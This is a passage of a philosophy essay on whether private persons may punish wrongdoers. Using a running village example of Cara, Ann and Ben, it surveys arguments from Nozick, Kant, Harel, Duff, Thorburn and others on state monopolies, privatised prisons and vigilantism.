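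It is less clear what the association may do if Cara has already kept Ann in the barn for a month. Nozick thinks it may punish Cara even if it finds that Ann was guilty. He argues that if a person knows an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain condition is met, she may do it only after finding out, from the best position she can feasibly reach, that the condition is met. Cara knows that locking Ann up would violate Ann's rights unless Ann is guilty, and she didn't properly find out whether Ann was. Nozick thinks that anyone who has properly established that Cara broke this rule may punish her, even if she violated no right of Ann's. He leaves open whether guilty people have procedural rights as well.

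Mack objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Nozick has shown only that Cara acted badly. Much bad behaviour doesn't give anyone the right to use force, and Nozick elsewhere allows force only against people who violate rights or risk doing so. Nozick therefore has to assume the procedural right he claims not to need. The same problem arises with the spiteful neighbour. If Ann had no right against him, it isn't obvious that anyone could punish him for acting wrongly.

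Nozick can reply that Cara's guess was risky. Someone who plays Russian roulette on a stranger imposes a risk on him even if the gun doesn't fire. Ann may have no complaint, but Cara acted on a hunch and would have locked Dan up if it had pointed to him. So Dan and the other villagers have a complaint, and they may stop her from guessing again. This justifies banning her method better than it justifies punishing her for having used it on Ann. Nozick admits that the association may not penalize her merely to help deter unreliable punishers.

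### What the association owes for the ban

If the association bans the independents' methods, Ben can no longer credibly threaten to punish a client who robs him. Nozick thinks the association must compensate the independents whom its ban disadvantages, and he compares Ben to an epileptic whom the law forbids to drive. The epileptic might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, so the people who are safer because of the ban should compensate him for the disadvantage it causes him. The cheapest way for the association to compensate the independents is to protect them against its own clients.

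The association doesn't have to pay the full cost of Ben's protection. If the cheapest protection costs £10 a year, and Ben used to spend £3 a year enforcing his own rights and could comfortably afford another £2, the association owes him the remaining £5. It owes nothing to a rich independent who could easily pay the whole price. It also has no duty to protect independents from one another, so if Ann had been an independent too, it would not have had to protect her from Cara.

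Nozick calls an organisation that has a monopoly but protects only its customers an ultraminimal state, and he thinks protecting the independents turns it into a minimal state. The paying clients bear the cost, which in Nozick's view they owe for a ban that makes them safer, so it isn't charity. Unlike Huemer's vigilante, Nozick's association may not bill people who decline its services.

The compensation suits Ben better than it suits Cara. Ben loses a way of protecting his savings and gets another in return. Cara was punishing a crime against somebody else, and protection from robbers doesn't replace that. Nozick could say that she isn't disadvantaged, because punishing other people's robbers isn't an important part of most people's lives. But then the association can take away her right to punish wrongs against strangers, which Locke gave to everyone, without compensating her for it.

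Mack mainly attacks the argument's assumption that payment can make up for the lack of consent. He draws on legal theory, which distinguishes two ways of protecting a right. Under a *property rule*, nobody may take your cow unless you agree to sell it, while under a *liability rule*, someone may take it without asking as long as he pays you what it was worth. Mack argues that Nozick defeats the anarchist only by treating the independents' rights as if a liability rule protected them. Yet Nozick insists on consent later in the book, when he objects to governments taking the fruits of people's labour. And if payment is enough, a state could tax everyone for a police force, provided that each person got protection worth at least what she paid. Nozick could then have defended an ordinary tax-funded state directly.

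Nozick answers part of this in the book. He considers the objection that if you have a right to forbid a risky act, you owe nothing for forbidding it, and if you don't, you should leave people alone. He replies that you may have a right to forbid it only if you compensate the people you stop. This seems right about the epileptic. Few people think he should drive, but the ban makes it harder for him to get to work, and his epilepsy isn't his fault. The reply is good enough as a defence of banning tea leaves.

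Nozick's argument works less well for a rival whose method is sound but hard to check. He says the association owes such a rival full compensation if it delays the rival while investigating. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that he never settles what the association owes to reliable associations it shuts down because they haven't proved their reliability. Rothbard was worried about these honest competitors.

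### Who punishes first, and who may pardon

Besides the race between Cara and Dan, Nozick describes other problems with letting everyone punish. If the first punishment rules out any others, Ann's sister can protect her from everyone else by locking her up for an afternoon. If others may add to a light sentence, nobody can pardon Ann. Suppose she deserves at most thirty days, and her sister holds her for one day and Dan for six. Even if Ben and nearly everyone else then want to let her go, a single angry neighbour can still impose the other twenty-three. Nozick also worries that sadists would compete to be the first to punish.

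The same problems would affect reparation if anyone could collect it, but Nozick has a solution for reparation. Ann owes the money to Ben, so Ben may choose who collects it. He is also more likely to accept the result if he chose the collector. But Ann doesn't owe her punishment to Ben, and other people are less safe if she goes unpunished, so it's not clear why he should choose who punishes her. If she had killed two people, letting the victims' relatives choose could leave two families competing to execute her.

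Nozick suggests that everyone may jointly hold the right to punish. The villagers would then have to act together, or appoint somebody to act for all of them. He is cautious about this suggestion, because it would be the only right of its kind in the state of nature. A joint right would give the dominant association an advantage over Cara. When Cara punishes Ann on her own, she pre-empts ninety-nine other people who had a say. When the association punishes Ann on behalf of its ninety clients, it pre-empts only ten. Nozick concludes that the association is more entitled to act than anyone else, but that it has no right to be dominant, just as a restaurant may serve the people who come in without having a right to their business.

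This is an attractive answer to the problem of many punishers, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of Nozick's argument. If the villagers hold the right jointly, Cara never had permission to punish Ann alone, and Nozick has given up the doctrine he took from Locke. In discussing what associations may do, he also says that no individual has a right that depends on 51 per cent of the others agreeing. And an association that includes most of the joint owners still lacks the agreement of the rest. If a hundred people own a field together, ninety can't normally sell it over the objections of the other ten. A joint right would therefore show that the association has a better claim to punish than Cara does, but not that its claim is good enough.

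### Whether strength decides

Nozick thinks Cara has every right that the association has, because everyone may stop a punisher whose method is unreliable. But only the strongest can do so without being punished in turn, so only the association's opinion about what is reliable gets enforced. Nozick calls this a de facto monopoly. He denies that might makes right, but accepts that "might does make enforced prohibitions".

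A second association could therefore ban the first one's methods on the same ground. Suppose the dominant association convicts anyone whom three of its clients accuse, and Cara helps to set up a small rival that hears both sides. The rival would be entitled to protect its members from the larger association's trials. It would probably lose the fight, but on Nozick's theory the winners would be violating its members' rights. Nozick admits that an acute problem arises when each of two groups sincerely believes its own method is reliable and the other's is dangerous. He doubts that any further procedure would settle the dispute, because the groups may disagree about that procedure too. So his argument defends a monopoly only if its methods are good enough, however powerful the association is.

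Nozick also denies that the association may, in self-defence, ban people from joining a rival that might grow strong enough to threaten its clients. The same reasoning would have let Cara stop her neighbours from forming the first association, and he rejects that ban too. Joining an association harms nobody unless someone later decides to misuse its strength, and he thinks people may not forbid an act merely because others might make a wrong decision afterwards.

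In Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, a chapter from his book *The Ethics of Liberty*, Rothbard makes the simpler objection that Nozick never shows that any state arose in this way. Nozick didn't claim that one had. A single possible state that violates no rights is enough to refute anarchists who say that every possible state must violate them. But Nozick's story does little to justify actual states, most of which began with conquest.

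The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case suggesting that history may matter less than both men supposed. A gang gains power through years of murder and plunder, then repents and uses that power only to protect people's rights. Most people would judge the resulting state mainly by what it does now. The encyclopedia also reports a defence of Nozick by the philosopher Ralf Bader, who compares unjust states with stolen property. He argues that stolen goods should go to whoever would have had them without the theft, and that an existing state should likewise become the kind of state that would have arisen if nobody had violated anyone's rights.

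Bader, in *De facto monopolies and the justification of the state*, also argues that a state can be justified in claiming a monopoly on force, but he concedes that it has no authority over its citizens and that they have no obligation to obey it. If he is right, the association may be permitted to keep Cara out of the barn, but it lacks the power to settle Ann's guilt for everyone else. Cara may not punish its guards for turning her away, provided that their methods are sound and they compensate her for any disadvantage. But she doesn't owe them obedience, and Dan doesn't have to accept their verdict on Ann.

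## The argument that private punishment is wrong even when it is accurate

Locke feared that people in Cara's position would be biased, and Nozick feared that their methods would be unreliable. Suppose neither problem arises. Ann did rob Ben, Cara has no stake in the quarrel, she has shown her evidence to Ann and everyone else in the village, and a month is the sentence a fair court would have given Ann. Several philosophers think Cara would still wrong Ann by locking her up, at least in the village that has a court.

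The law reaches the same result. The legal theorist Malcolm Thorburn (2008), in *Justifications, Powers, and Authority*, describes a prison officer who punishes an offender before the court has passed sentence. The law treats the officer as a vigilante, even though punishing offenders is his job and even if the court later decides on the same penalty. Similarly, a police officer normally may not search a house without a warrant, even if a justice of the peace would have granted one.

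Rules against private punishment might exist only to prevent mistakes. Red lights, for example, apply even to careful drivers on empty roads, because drivers aren't good at judging when it is safe to ignore one. If preventing mistakes were the only reason for the rules, Cara would have broken a useful rule by punishing Ann, but Ann would have no complaint of her own, because she got what she deserved. Kant and his followers think Ann does have a complaint about who made the decision to punish her.

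### Kant on depending on someone else's choice

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) argued in the *Doctrine of Right*, the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), that only a superior can punish, as Hobbes and Pufendorf had. He did not argue this out of sympathy for criminals. He wrote that if the people of an island agreed to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, they should first execute the last murderer in their prison. Kant treated what an offender deserves and who may punish him as separate questions. Murphy (1969), in *A paradox in Locke's Theory of Natural Rights*, notes that Kant also ridiculed the idea of a war fought to punish another country, and that he recognised only one natural right, the right to freedom.

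Freedom here means independence from other people's choices. Thorburn, citing the Kant scholar Arthur Ripstein, explains that each person alone decides what purposes her body and property will serve. Her freedom doesn't depend on how many options she has. Thorburn points out in a later essay, *Judgment, Communication, and Coercion*, that a slave with a generous master may have more choices than some free people do. The slave is still unfree because the master can take those choices away whenever he likes.

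Kant allows force that removes an obstacle to someone's freedom, so Cara may knock the knife out of Ann's hand. But people can disagree about what counts as an obstacle. Suppose Ann honestly believes that Ben owed her the twenty pounds, while Cara has looked into it and believes he didn't. If Cara's opinion settles what happens to Ann, then Ann depends on Cara's choice, and if Ann's opinion settles it, Ben depends on Ann's. Kant thinks that, without a common judge, each person has a right to do what seems right and good to them and no duty to defer to anyone else. Cara may be right about the debt, but Ann disputes it, and nothing about Cara gives her the authority to settle the dispute.

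In *Force and Freedom* (2009), Ripstein stresses that this problem would arise even among good people. They would still need someone to decide how general principles apply to a particular quarrel. They would need rules about property, since nobody can put all her neighbours under a new duty just by fencing a field. And each would need some assurance that the others had to follow the same rules.

Kant's solution is a will that belongs to everyone together and acts through a legislature, courts and officials. Philosophers call it omnilateral, in contrast to one person's unilateral will. If a court sentences Ann, she has to put up with a judgment she disagrees with. But Cara would have had to do the same if the court had acquitted Ann, so neither woman is imposing her will on the other.

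Kant and Locke therefore both recommend a court, but for different reasons. Alexander Volokh (2026), a legal scholar who describes his own perspective as Lockean, reports the contrast in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* Lockeans think liberty exists independently of the state, which is a tool for protecting it, so in principle anyone who protected it as well could take the state's place. Kantians think protecting liberty requires a state. Kant adds that people who can't avoid living near one another have a duty to set up public institutions and may force reluctant neighbours to join, so he doesn't need the consent that Locke struggled to find.

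The argument is weaker if Ann confesses and agrees that a month is fair, because Cara is then hardly imposing a disputed opinion on her. A Kantian could reply that Ann is still like the lucky slave, since her freedom depends on Cara's continuing to judge well. But the comparison exaggerates Cara's power. Unlike a slave's master, she may do only what the law of nature allows, and her neighbours may stop her if she goes further. Still, in the first village only other individuals can judge whether she has gone further. The argument seems to me strongest where reasonable people could disagree. With a knife and three witnesses, they can hardly disagree about Ann's guilt, but they can disagree about the length of her sentence.

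Kant says that people who choose to stay in a lawless condition do one another no wrong when they fight, since whatever one may do the others may do too. But he thinks they do wrong by staying in that condition. So in the first village Cara would not be wronging Ann in particular, though she, Ann and Ben would all be at fault for failing to set up a court. Read strictly, this view would also excuse Cara for locking up Dan, who robbed nobody, so it is hard to accept without some limit. Ann has a complaint of her own only in the second village, where Cara bypasses a court that could have judged them both.

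### Whose judgment a sentence carries out

The Israeli legal philosopher Alon Harel (2007) reaches a similar conclusion in *Why Only the State May Inflict Criminal Sanctions*, without relying on Kant's account of property and disputes. He is replying to the view that the state should punish because it is more likely than anyone else to work out what wrongdoers deserve. If that were the only reason, private people could punish whenever they worked this out equally well. Harel links the view he rejects to proposals for private prisons, private probation services and shaming penalties.

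On Harel's account, a criminal sanction has to carry out the state's judgment that the act was wrong and that the penalty is appropriate. When Cara locks Ann up, she acts on her own judgment that she has a good enough reason. Even if the court would have agreed with her in every detail, she would not be carrying out its judgment. The court cannot correct this by approving the month of confinement afterwards, because that would give Cara's private judgment more weight than it should have.

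Cara might answer that she was punishing a wrong, and never claimed to be enforcing the criminal law. Harel therefore needs to explain why a private person can't punish wrongs on her own account. According to Thorburn, Harel's book *Why Law Matters* (2014) does this by treating punishment as a way of communicating condemnation. Harel thinks that the condemnation works only if it comes from someone whose judgments "count legitimately as superior" to the offender's, and that otherwise the supposed punishment is just violence.

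Thorburn shares Harel's conclusion but finds this explanation unconvincing, and he seems to be right. Anyone can judge that Ann did wrong and tell her so to her face, as Ben's friends probably will. But private people may not express that judgment by locking her up. If so, the confinement needs explaining more than the message does, and Thorburn explains it by returning to independence. Confining Ann interferes with something that is hers to control, while scolding her doesn't.

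### Hiring out the barn

Suppose that the second village's court convicts Ann and sentences her to a month's confinement, but has no prison, so it pays Cara to keep her in the barn. In *Outsourcing Violence?*, Harel reports that many theorists see nothing wrong in principle with this, because the state has made the decision and the private person only carries it out, but Harel rejects that distinction.

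Harel and the legal theorist Avihay Dorfman developed the reply in *The Case Against Privatization* (2012), a paper about prisons and mercenaries. They argue that a private person can conform to the state's order but cannot execute it. Her act remains her own, so it doesn't condemn the crime on the state's behalf.

The difference depends on how she fills the gaps in her instructions. No contract can cover everything that might happen in a month. If Ann falls ill on the twelfth day, or her sister asks to visit, Cara has to decide what to do. Volokh explains that she then shows what Dorfman and Harel call "fidelity by reason", doing the job conscientiously but from her own point of view. A public official shows "fidelity by deference". He belongs to a body of officials who work out together what the public interest requires, and politicians can step in at any time to change how they work. He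 needn't ask a minister about each visitor, as long as the minister could tell him what to do.

In 2009 the Israeli Supreme Court accepted a similar argument when it struck down a law permitting a private prison. As Volokh reports, the court held that a company driven by economic considerations would violate prisoners' rights even if it treated them exactly as the state's prisons did. Volokh objects that this compares an ideal public service with the worst sort of business. Some prison officers care only about their pay, and some contractors are former officials who want to do the job well.

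In *Against Privatization as Such*, Dorfman and Harel (2015) extend the case beyond punishment and war. They argue that privatisation cuts citizens off from decisions and weakens their sense of shared responsibility. That seems plausible for a village that pays Cara and then forgets about Ann. But as Volokh says, it is a claim about how people behave, and it needs evidence.

Critics have raised several objections to the argument about prisons. Thorburn observes that when governments hire advertising agencies to tell people to stop smoking, nobody thinks the message stops being the government's. Governments could even hire an agency to word an official apology. *Punishment, Schpunishment* (2015), a summary of a critique of Harel's book, adds that even if only public officials could "punish" in his sense, it would be unclear why punishing should outweigh everything else. If private guards treated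 prisoners much better, the village might reasonably give up some symbolism. The argument also assumes that punishment is meant to condemn, so someone who wants it to deter, reform or simply repay offenders can ignore the argument.

Dorfman and Harel also concede that a private company's staff could count as public officials if they gave up the company's own purposes and deferred to the state in everything, though they call this "fantastic". Volokh replies that a government could require much of this by contract. If he is right, the objection applies only to badly controlled jailers, and a court could hire Cara if she agreed to take orders. His reply doesn't help Cara if she acts without a court, because she would have no orders to follow.

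### Answering to fellow citizens

The British philosopher Antony Duff gives a different account of why the court should deal with Ann. Thorburn traces Harel's emphasis on communication largely to Duff, who objects to treating punishment as a mere threat because threats also work on dogs. Respecting Ann as someone who can understand reasons means telling her that she did wrong and expecting her to respond.

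Duff and Sandra Marshall say that crimes are public wrongs, and Mendlow contrasts their view with Blackstone's. Blackstone thought that the law punishes robbery for the mischief it does to the public, and that if robbery were only an injury to private property, paying damages might be enough. On Blackstone's view, Ann would stand trial for setting a bad example. Duff and Marshall think she should stand trial for what she did to Ben, which is a public wrong because it properly concerns everyone in his political community. In his later work, Duff compares the state to a university that disciplines a student for copying a classmate's essay. The student has attacked a value the university exists to uphold, and robbery attacks the values that let people live together as citizens.

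This view gives Cara more standing than Harel's does. If Ann has to answer to her fellow citizens, then Cara, as one of them, may ask her to explain herself. But Cara can't accept Ann's explanation on behalf of Dan and the other villagers, or decide for them that a month settles the matter. A trial gives Ann one occasion to admit the robbery, deny it or offer an excuse, and one answer that counts for everybody.

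Duff's account applies less where there is no political community. In the first village, Ann still owes Ben an explanation, but the villagers share no citizenship that would make her answerable to all of them together. That may be why Cara's act seems less presumptuous there.

A more awkward question is why Ann should answer to the public before she answers to Ben. Mendlow points out that in ordinary life the victim of a wrong decides whether to complain, what to demand and whether to forgive, and other people hold back. If you break a promise to my brother and he forgives you, I would look foolish if I carried on the quarrel. Prosecutors, by contrast, bring the case in the state's name and let the victim take part largely as a favour. Mendlow thinks the state can probably justify pushing Ben aside, because prosecutions run by victims would produce serious injustices. That reason is sensible,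 but it depends on results, and a perfectly fair Ben would not produce those injustices. Duff's supporters therefore need another reason why he must give way.

### The citizen as a temporary constable

If people's bodies are theirs to control, it is puzzling that the law lets strangers arrest them, or injure them in defence of someone else. Thorburn answers that the law lets people do these things only as stand-ins for the state, and that someone making an arrest is briefly a public official.

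Thorburn compares the arrangement to a chain of command. A justice of the peace decides whether to issue a warrant. A constable may decide for himself only when he can't practicably reach a justice, and an ordinary citizen only when she can't practicably reach a constable. She has the lowest rank and the narrowest powers, and she must hand the decision back as soon as someone above her is available. Thorburn cites in support a 1986 Canadian judgment in which the Alberta Court of Appeal traced citizen's arrest to the duties that subjects owed King Henry II and called it "the exercise of a state function".

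Thorburn argues that private people may use force only when the state has no other way to protect someone's rights. This could explain why Cara may defend Ben but not punish Ann. No constable can reach the road in time to stop a robbery, but punishment can wait until one is available. Mendlow similarly argues that private people living under a working state may confine or even kill someone to prevent serious and imminent harm, but not just to condemn her. Even if punishment in general prevents a great deal of harm, nobody could credibly claim that each individual punishment prevents imminent harm.

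In *Justification under Authority*, the Oxford legal philosopher John Gardner (2010) accepts part of this account and rejects the rest. He distinguishes between a permission and a power. An arrest is an exercise of power because it gives the suspect a duty not to resist and bystanders a duty not to obstruct. Self-defence changes nobody's duties in this way. The law already permits everyone to use necessary and proportionate force, and someone who fights off an attacker is using that permission. The court will later decide how much force was necessary, without deferring to her opinion.

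Gardner also thinks Thorburn has the common law backwards, because police powers are extensions of what any ordinary person may do. In many common-law countries, a citizen may lawfully arrest someone for a past offence only if somebody actually committed it, whereas a police officer needs only reasonable suspicion. As for the duties of medieval subjects, Gardner replies that a rule's historical origin doesn't settle what authority it has now.

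Gardner's argument about self-defence is stronger than Thorburn's. In the first village, Cara has no state to stand in for, yet hardly anyone would say that she must let Ben be stabbed. Thorburn could fairly reply that he was describing Anglo-American criminal law, not people's moral rights. But then his account of temporary officials doesn't cover what Cara may do where there is no law.

His point about necessity is a good one, and it doesn't depend on the temporary officials. Cara also makes a unilateral judgment when she defends Ben, and she could be wrong, since Ben may have attacked first. She may act on her judgment anyway, because Ben would lose his savings or his life if she waited for a better one. Necessity neatly separates defence from punishment in the second village, but in the first it does so only if the villagers have time to set up a court. If Ann is likely to rob someone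 else next week, and only the prospect of punishment will stop her, the villagers could plead necessity for the barn as well. Kant's followers can insist that the village start work on a court at once, but the village would still have no court in the meantime.

### A boycott, a league fine and a locked room

Husak's examples of punishment by schools, leagues and employers are a problem for anyone who thinks that only public bodies may punish. He argues that the claim that only the state may punish is either trivial or false. It is trivially true if "punishment" means state punishment. If it means that only the state may punish conduct that is also a crime, it is false, because a college athletics programme may suspend a runner for taking a banned drug even when taking the drug is illegal.

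According to Mendlow, Husak allows that the state might have sole authority over the most severe punishments but sees no good way to rank punishments by severity. It is hard to say, for example, whether a year of being shunned is worse than a week in jail. Mendlow's narrower monopoly doesn't require a ranking, because his test is whether a punishment intrudes on something that a moral right protects.

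If Ann keeps a shop, a boycott of it passes the test, though the villagers might still be acting meanly or unfairly. A league fine passes because the player consented, which Mendlow explains by comparing the fine to a rugby tackle. Throwing a stranger to the ground needs a strong justification, but tackling an opponent is justified simply because he chose to play. The tackle doesn't override the player's right not to be touched, because he has agreed that the right doesn't cover tackles. A league couldn't fine a spectator on the same basis.

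Whether locking someone in a room passes the test depends on who is locked in. Parents restrict a child's movements when they send her to her room as punishment, but they also do so for other reasons, such as keeping her away from a bonfire. Mendlow suggests that a child's right to move about may be narrower against her parents than against other people. Ann is an adult, Cara isn't her mother, and Ann hasn't agreed to anything, so locking her in the barn fails the test, however accurate Cara was.

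Most of Husak's examples pass the test, which is part of its appeal. But the way it classifies sanctions can seem arbitrary. It allows a boycott that closes Ann's shop and drives her out of the village, but does not allow a neighbour to take five pounds from her till as a punishment.

Forfeiture causes a deeper difficulty. Mendlow says that consent narrows what a right protects, so the league's fine doesn't invade one. Defenders of forfeiture say something similar about wrongdoing. If Ann's robbery shrank her right to liberty by a month, holding her in the barn for a month doesn't invade that right either, and Cara passes the test. To avoid this, Mendlow has to treat forfeiture differently from consent, perhaps by saying that Ann's right still covers the month and that only a court's sentence can remove its protection. That may well be true, but it assumes the monopoly on punishment that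 the argument is meant to explain.

Even so, Husak's examples weaken the argument less than they seem to. Murphy accepts that punishment exists outside government, in families for instance, where a father can punish his son but the son can't punish his father. He says that punishment there also depends on one person's authority over the other. And he thinks that the right to punish in these ways isn't plausibly one that people could entrust to a government to give it the power to punish criminals. A league's power to fine its players is little evidence about whether Cara, who has no authority over Ann, may imprison her.

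### Whether "public" means more than a better procedure

Harel's and Duff's arguments both depend on the idea that a court acts for everyone while Cara acts for herself. A sceptic may suspect this only means that courts have better rules, like the ones that made Huemer's vigilante look more and more like a sheriff. If Cara followed all of those rules in her barn, perhaps she would differ from a court only in name.

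Dorfman and Harel have an answer, but it promises too much. Volokh explains that for them an official acts in the citizens' name if he defers to their point of view, so that his decisions are really theirs. Volokh compares this with buying a present. If a friend tries hard to choose what I would like, he is still choosing for me, and I am not the author of his choice. With a whole population the difficulty is much greater, because its members want different things. Juries raise another problem. They are private people who apply their own views, and a politician who tried to guide them would be committing a crime. Independent election commissions also work best when politicians can't interfere. Dorfman and Harel defend such commissions on the ground that the community chose to insulate them, but if the community can choose that, it is hard to see why it can't choose a contractor. (They apply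 the same theory to decisions by artificial intelligence.)

A more modest answer is that "public" can mean that the people subject to a court have an equal say in how it works. This doesn't require Ann to be the author of her own sentence. Two courts could have identical rules and equally good judges. The villagers set up the first, and can change its rules or dismiss its judges. A foreign nobleman set up the second, and runs it conscientiously as he thinks best. Many people would object to having no say in the second court even if it never made a mistake, much as people under colonial rule objected to courts that were sometimes quite fair. This answer would also give Wellman the reason he needed for saying that a neighbouring country with better judges may not take over the village's court.

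If we count an equal say as part of a good procedure, the sceptic is right that "public" refers to nothing beyond good procedure. But the argument needed a part whose value doesn't lie in reaching correct verdicts, and an equal say has that kind of value. Cara can copy the court's rules of evidence, but to give Ann an equal say in the barn she would have to let the villagers overrule her, and that would begin to turn the barn into a court.

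### Punishment by an unjust state

If a court must be public in this sense, the courts of many governments don't qualify. Volokh points out that on Dorfman and Harel's definition, officials in a thoroughly corrupt and authoritarian country are private persons. Thorburn likewise requires the state to show that it interferes with people's rights for a public purpose and only as far as necessary, and a regime that jails its critics plainly can't show that.

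Ordinary crime under such a regime is a harder case. Suppose a dictator's court convicts Ann of robbing Ben, on good evidence, and jails her for a month. Dorfman and Harel seem committed to saying that she suffers much the same wrong as she would in Cara's barn. Yet most people would object far more to the dictator's treatment of journalists than to his treatment of robbers, which suggests that accuracy and proportion matter a good deal even when the punisher lacks standing.

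Kant, at the other extreme, denied that subjects may rebel even against a tyrant, because rebels would replace a public judgment, however bad, with their own unilateral one. Ripstein softens this with a distinction Kant draws elsewhere between despotism, which has law and force without freedom, and barbarism, which has only force. A barbaric regime is not a state at all, so its subjects owe it no obedience. But a great many unjust governments are not barbaric, and Kant would still tell Ben to put up with their courts.

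Dorfman and Harel's position is less favorable to governments, but it doesn't give Cara the right to punish. If the dictator's jailers have no more standing than she has, she takes nothing away from a public authority by acting in their place, but she doesn't gain any standing by doing so.

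## The case for vigilantes when the state fails

Suppose the constable in the second village stops answering calls for help. Ann robs Ben, everyone knows she did it, and nobody arrests her. If Ben gave up his right to punish, he did so in exchange for protection he isn't getting. A farmer who pays a neighbour to guard his sheep may guard them himself when the neighbour doesn't turn up, and it seems Ben should likewise get his right back.

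Philosophers who disagree about how states acquired a monopoly on punishment can still agree that a state may lose it, so this argument doesn't depend on John Locke's account of consent. Locke said that people give up the power to punish only where they can appeal to the law for protection. Wellman defends a monopoly that doesn't require consent, but it too lasts only as long as the court is adequate. Simmons thinks most people never gave up the right at all.

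The right to punish can also return when only part of the state fails. Rebekah Locke describes a "pseudo-state of nature", in which laws and offices survive but the state has failed in some critical function, such as punishing criminals. If the constable still mends the roads but ignores robberies, Ben recovers only the power to punish robbers, and only until the constable resumes that work. Locke uses this idea to answer Harel's objection that private punishment disrupts the state's proper functioning. Cara can't disrupt a function the state has already stopped performing. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Harel's other objection, that Cara would be carrying out her own judgment and not the community's.

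Ben and Cara also regain only the permission to punish that they had in the first village. It is limited by proportion and by the evidence, and it gives them no authority to settle Ann's guilt for anyone else.

### Dumsday's four situations

Dumsday argues that vigilantism is sometimes permissible and, at least for some people, obligatory. Rebekah Locke sets out the four situations he has in mind:

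1. The state has good laws but fails to enforce them, for example because the police are corrupt or inept.
2. The state lacks a law it ought to have, or punishes a serious crime far too lightly. Dumsday's example is a week in jail for murder.
3. The state has enacted evil laws.
4. The state has good laws and enforces them, but the vigilante has a skill that the police lack, such as tracking down fugitives.

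The first situation fits the argument from a broken bargain. The fourth doesn't, because the state has kept its side, so a gifted tracker who refuses to answer to the police needs some other justification. The second is hard to limit. A one-week sentence for murder is absurd, but Ben may think a one-month sentence for robbery is absurd too. Rebekah Locke tries to limit the second and third situations by comparing the law with the general morality of the citizens. But a law that left a despised minority unprotected would wrongly pass this test if most citizens approved of it.

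Robinson offers ten rules for people considering vigilante action. Under these rules, Cara could act only against a serious failure of justice that she had no lawful way to fix. She would have to recruit as many neighbours as possible, warn the constable, consider anything that might excuse Ann, and publish afterwards what she had done and why. She would also have to stop if it became clear that the constable would never change. That last rule is odd if Ben's right returns because nobody protects him, since he needs that right most when the failure is permanent. The rule makes more sense if the point of vigilantism is to shame the government into doing its job.

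Ahmad (2017), in *Vigilantism in Moral Philosophy*, sets six conditions for justified vigilantism, and a group that met them all would resemble a small court. The legal system must have broken down to an extraordinary degree, and the vigilantes must use impartial and publicly known procedures, punish in proportion, protect vulnerable people, try to repair the underlying social problem and actually advance justice.

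### Brennan on resisting officials

The American philosopher Jason Brennan starts with officials who commit injustices. In Reason's *When Nonviolence Isn't Enough*, he says most people accept the *special immunity thesis*, that attacking or deceiving a government agent in self-defence is much harder to justify than doing the same to a private person. He defends the *moral parity thesis*, that people have the same right of self-defence against both. In *Is Belief In the Moral Parity Thesis Dangerous?*, he imagines deciding that caffeine is dangerous and trying to lock coffee drinkers in his basement for thirty days. Anyone he grabbed may fight back. He thinks people may also fight off a police officer who tries to arrest them under an unjust drug law, although it would often be unwise.

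The thesis is most persuasive when the police side with the attackers. In 1965, as Robinson recounts, the police chief of Bogalusa, Louisiana, told Robert Hicks to hand over two civil rights activists who were staying with him, or expect a visit from the Ku Klux Klan. Hicks helped found a local branch of the Deacons for Defense and Justice, an armed group of black men, and its members returned fire when Klansmen shot at his house. If one of the men shooting had been a police officer, it is hard to see why Hicks should have had to let him keep shooting.

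A right to defend people against officials doesn't imply a right to do the officials' job. A patient may defend herself against a violent surgeon, but that doesn't entitle her to operate on anyone. Brennan says in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Is It Time for Private Punishment?* that his book *When All Else Fails* (2018) is about defence. Someone who shot the police officers killing George Floyd would have been trying to save Floyd, not to punish them.

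John Locke's case for leaving punishment to the state assumes that the state is competently trying to punish people. In a brief discussion of punishment, Brennan argues that American authorities have shown that they won't punish police officers for brutality except in unusual circumstances, so Locke's argument gives nobody a reason to leave those officers to the courts. He adds that other arguments against private punishment may still succeed, and that a follower of Kant could supply one.

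A review of Brennan's *When All Else Fails* in The Philosophers' Magazine suggests that moral parity may be close to a disguised tautology. Whenever someone names a feature that protects officials, Brennan can imagine a private person who has it too. If the feature would also protect her, officials and private people are on a par, and if it wouldn't, the feature is irrelevant. The test works badly for a feature such as acting on a fair court's orders, because a private person who had it would be well on the way to being an official.

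### Breaking the law to uphold it

MacDonald thinks vigilantes have a divided attitude to the law. They usually break it, since their punishments amount to battery or murder, in order to enforce it against someone else. He judges them by the rule of law, which at its core forbids the arbitrary use of power. He concentrates on procedure because vigilantes enforce rules more than they make them.

Most vigilantes fall short of fair procedure at every stage. Police have rules for handling evidence, running line-ups and questioning witnesses. In court, the accused can learn the charges and challenge the witnesses, and the prosecution has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. A convicted person can appeal and has some protection against cruel punishments. Vigilantes often don't know these rules or don't see the point of them, and MacDonald says they nearly always kill or beat the people they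 punish.

His strongest criticism applies even to a vigilante who has caught the right person. Suppose Ann kills Ben in a quarrel, in front of three neighbours. Cara knows who did it but may not know whether it was murder or manslaughter, which may depend on whether Ann meant to kill Ben or lashed out when he grabbed her. A court has to be satisfied about each element of the crime separately, and Cara may not know what the elements are.

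Rebekah Locke replies that vigilantes should have to be more certain than courts, because legal technicalities don't hold them back. They can collect evidence, interview witnesses and hear the accused, and she thinks they may judge better than a court whose jurors have taken bribes. She has a point about some technicalities, since courts that exclude reliable evidence because the police obtained it illegally are protecting privacy rather than accuracy. But people can easily be certain and wrong. In one of MacDonald's cases, a man beat a disabled neighbour and set him on fire after people had mistakenly accused the victim of being a paedophile. Requiring certainty wouldn't help much against a killer who already felt certain, but requiring him to let someone else question the witnesses might.

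MacDonald defends a presumption against vigilantism that can give way if officials are unavailable or corrupt enough, but he offers no formula for deciding when. He also points out that officials sometimes do nothing because they have correctly decided that another case is more urgent. Ben then has to wait, but the state hasn't broken its bargain with him.

### No state within reach

In 2011 rebel fighters from Misrata captured the deposed Libyan ruler Muammar Gaddafi, stabbed him with a bayonet and beat him. He appeared lifeless by the time an ambulance took him away. It remains unclear whether he died from the beating, from shrapnel or from a later gunshot. Carnegie Council's *Vigilante Justice* (2012) reports that six months after the rebels' victory Libya still had no unified army or government, and militias were punishing people who had been loyal to Gaddafi.

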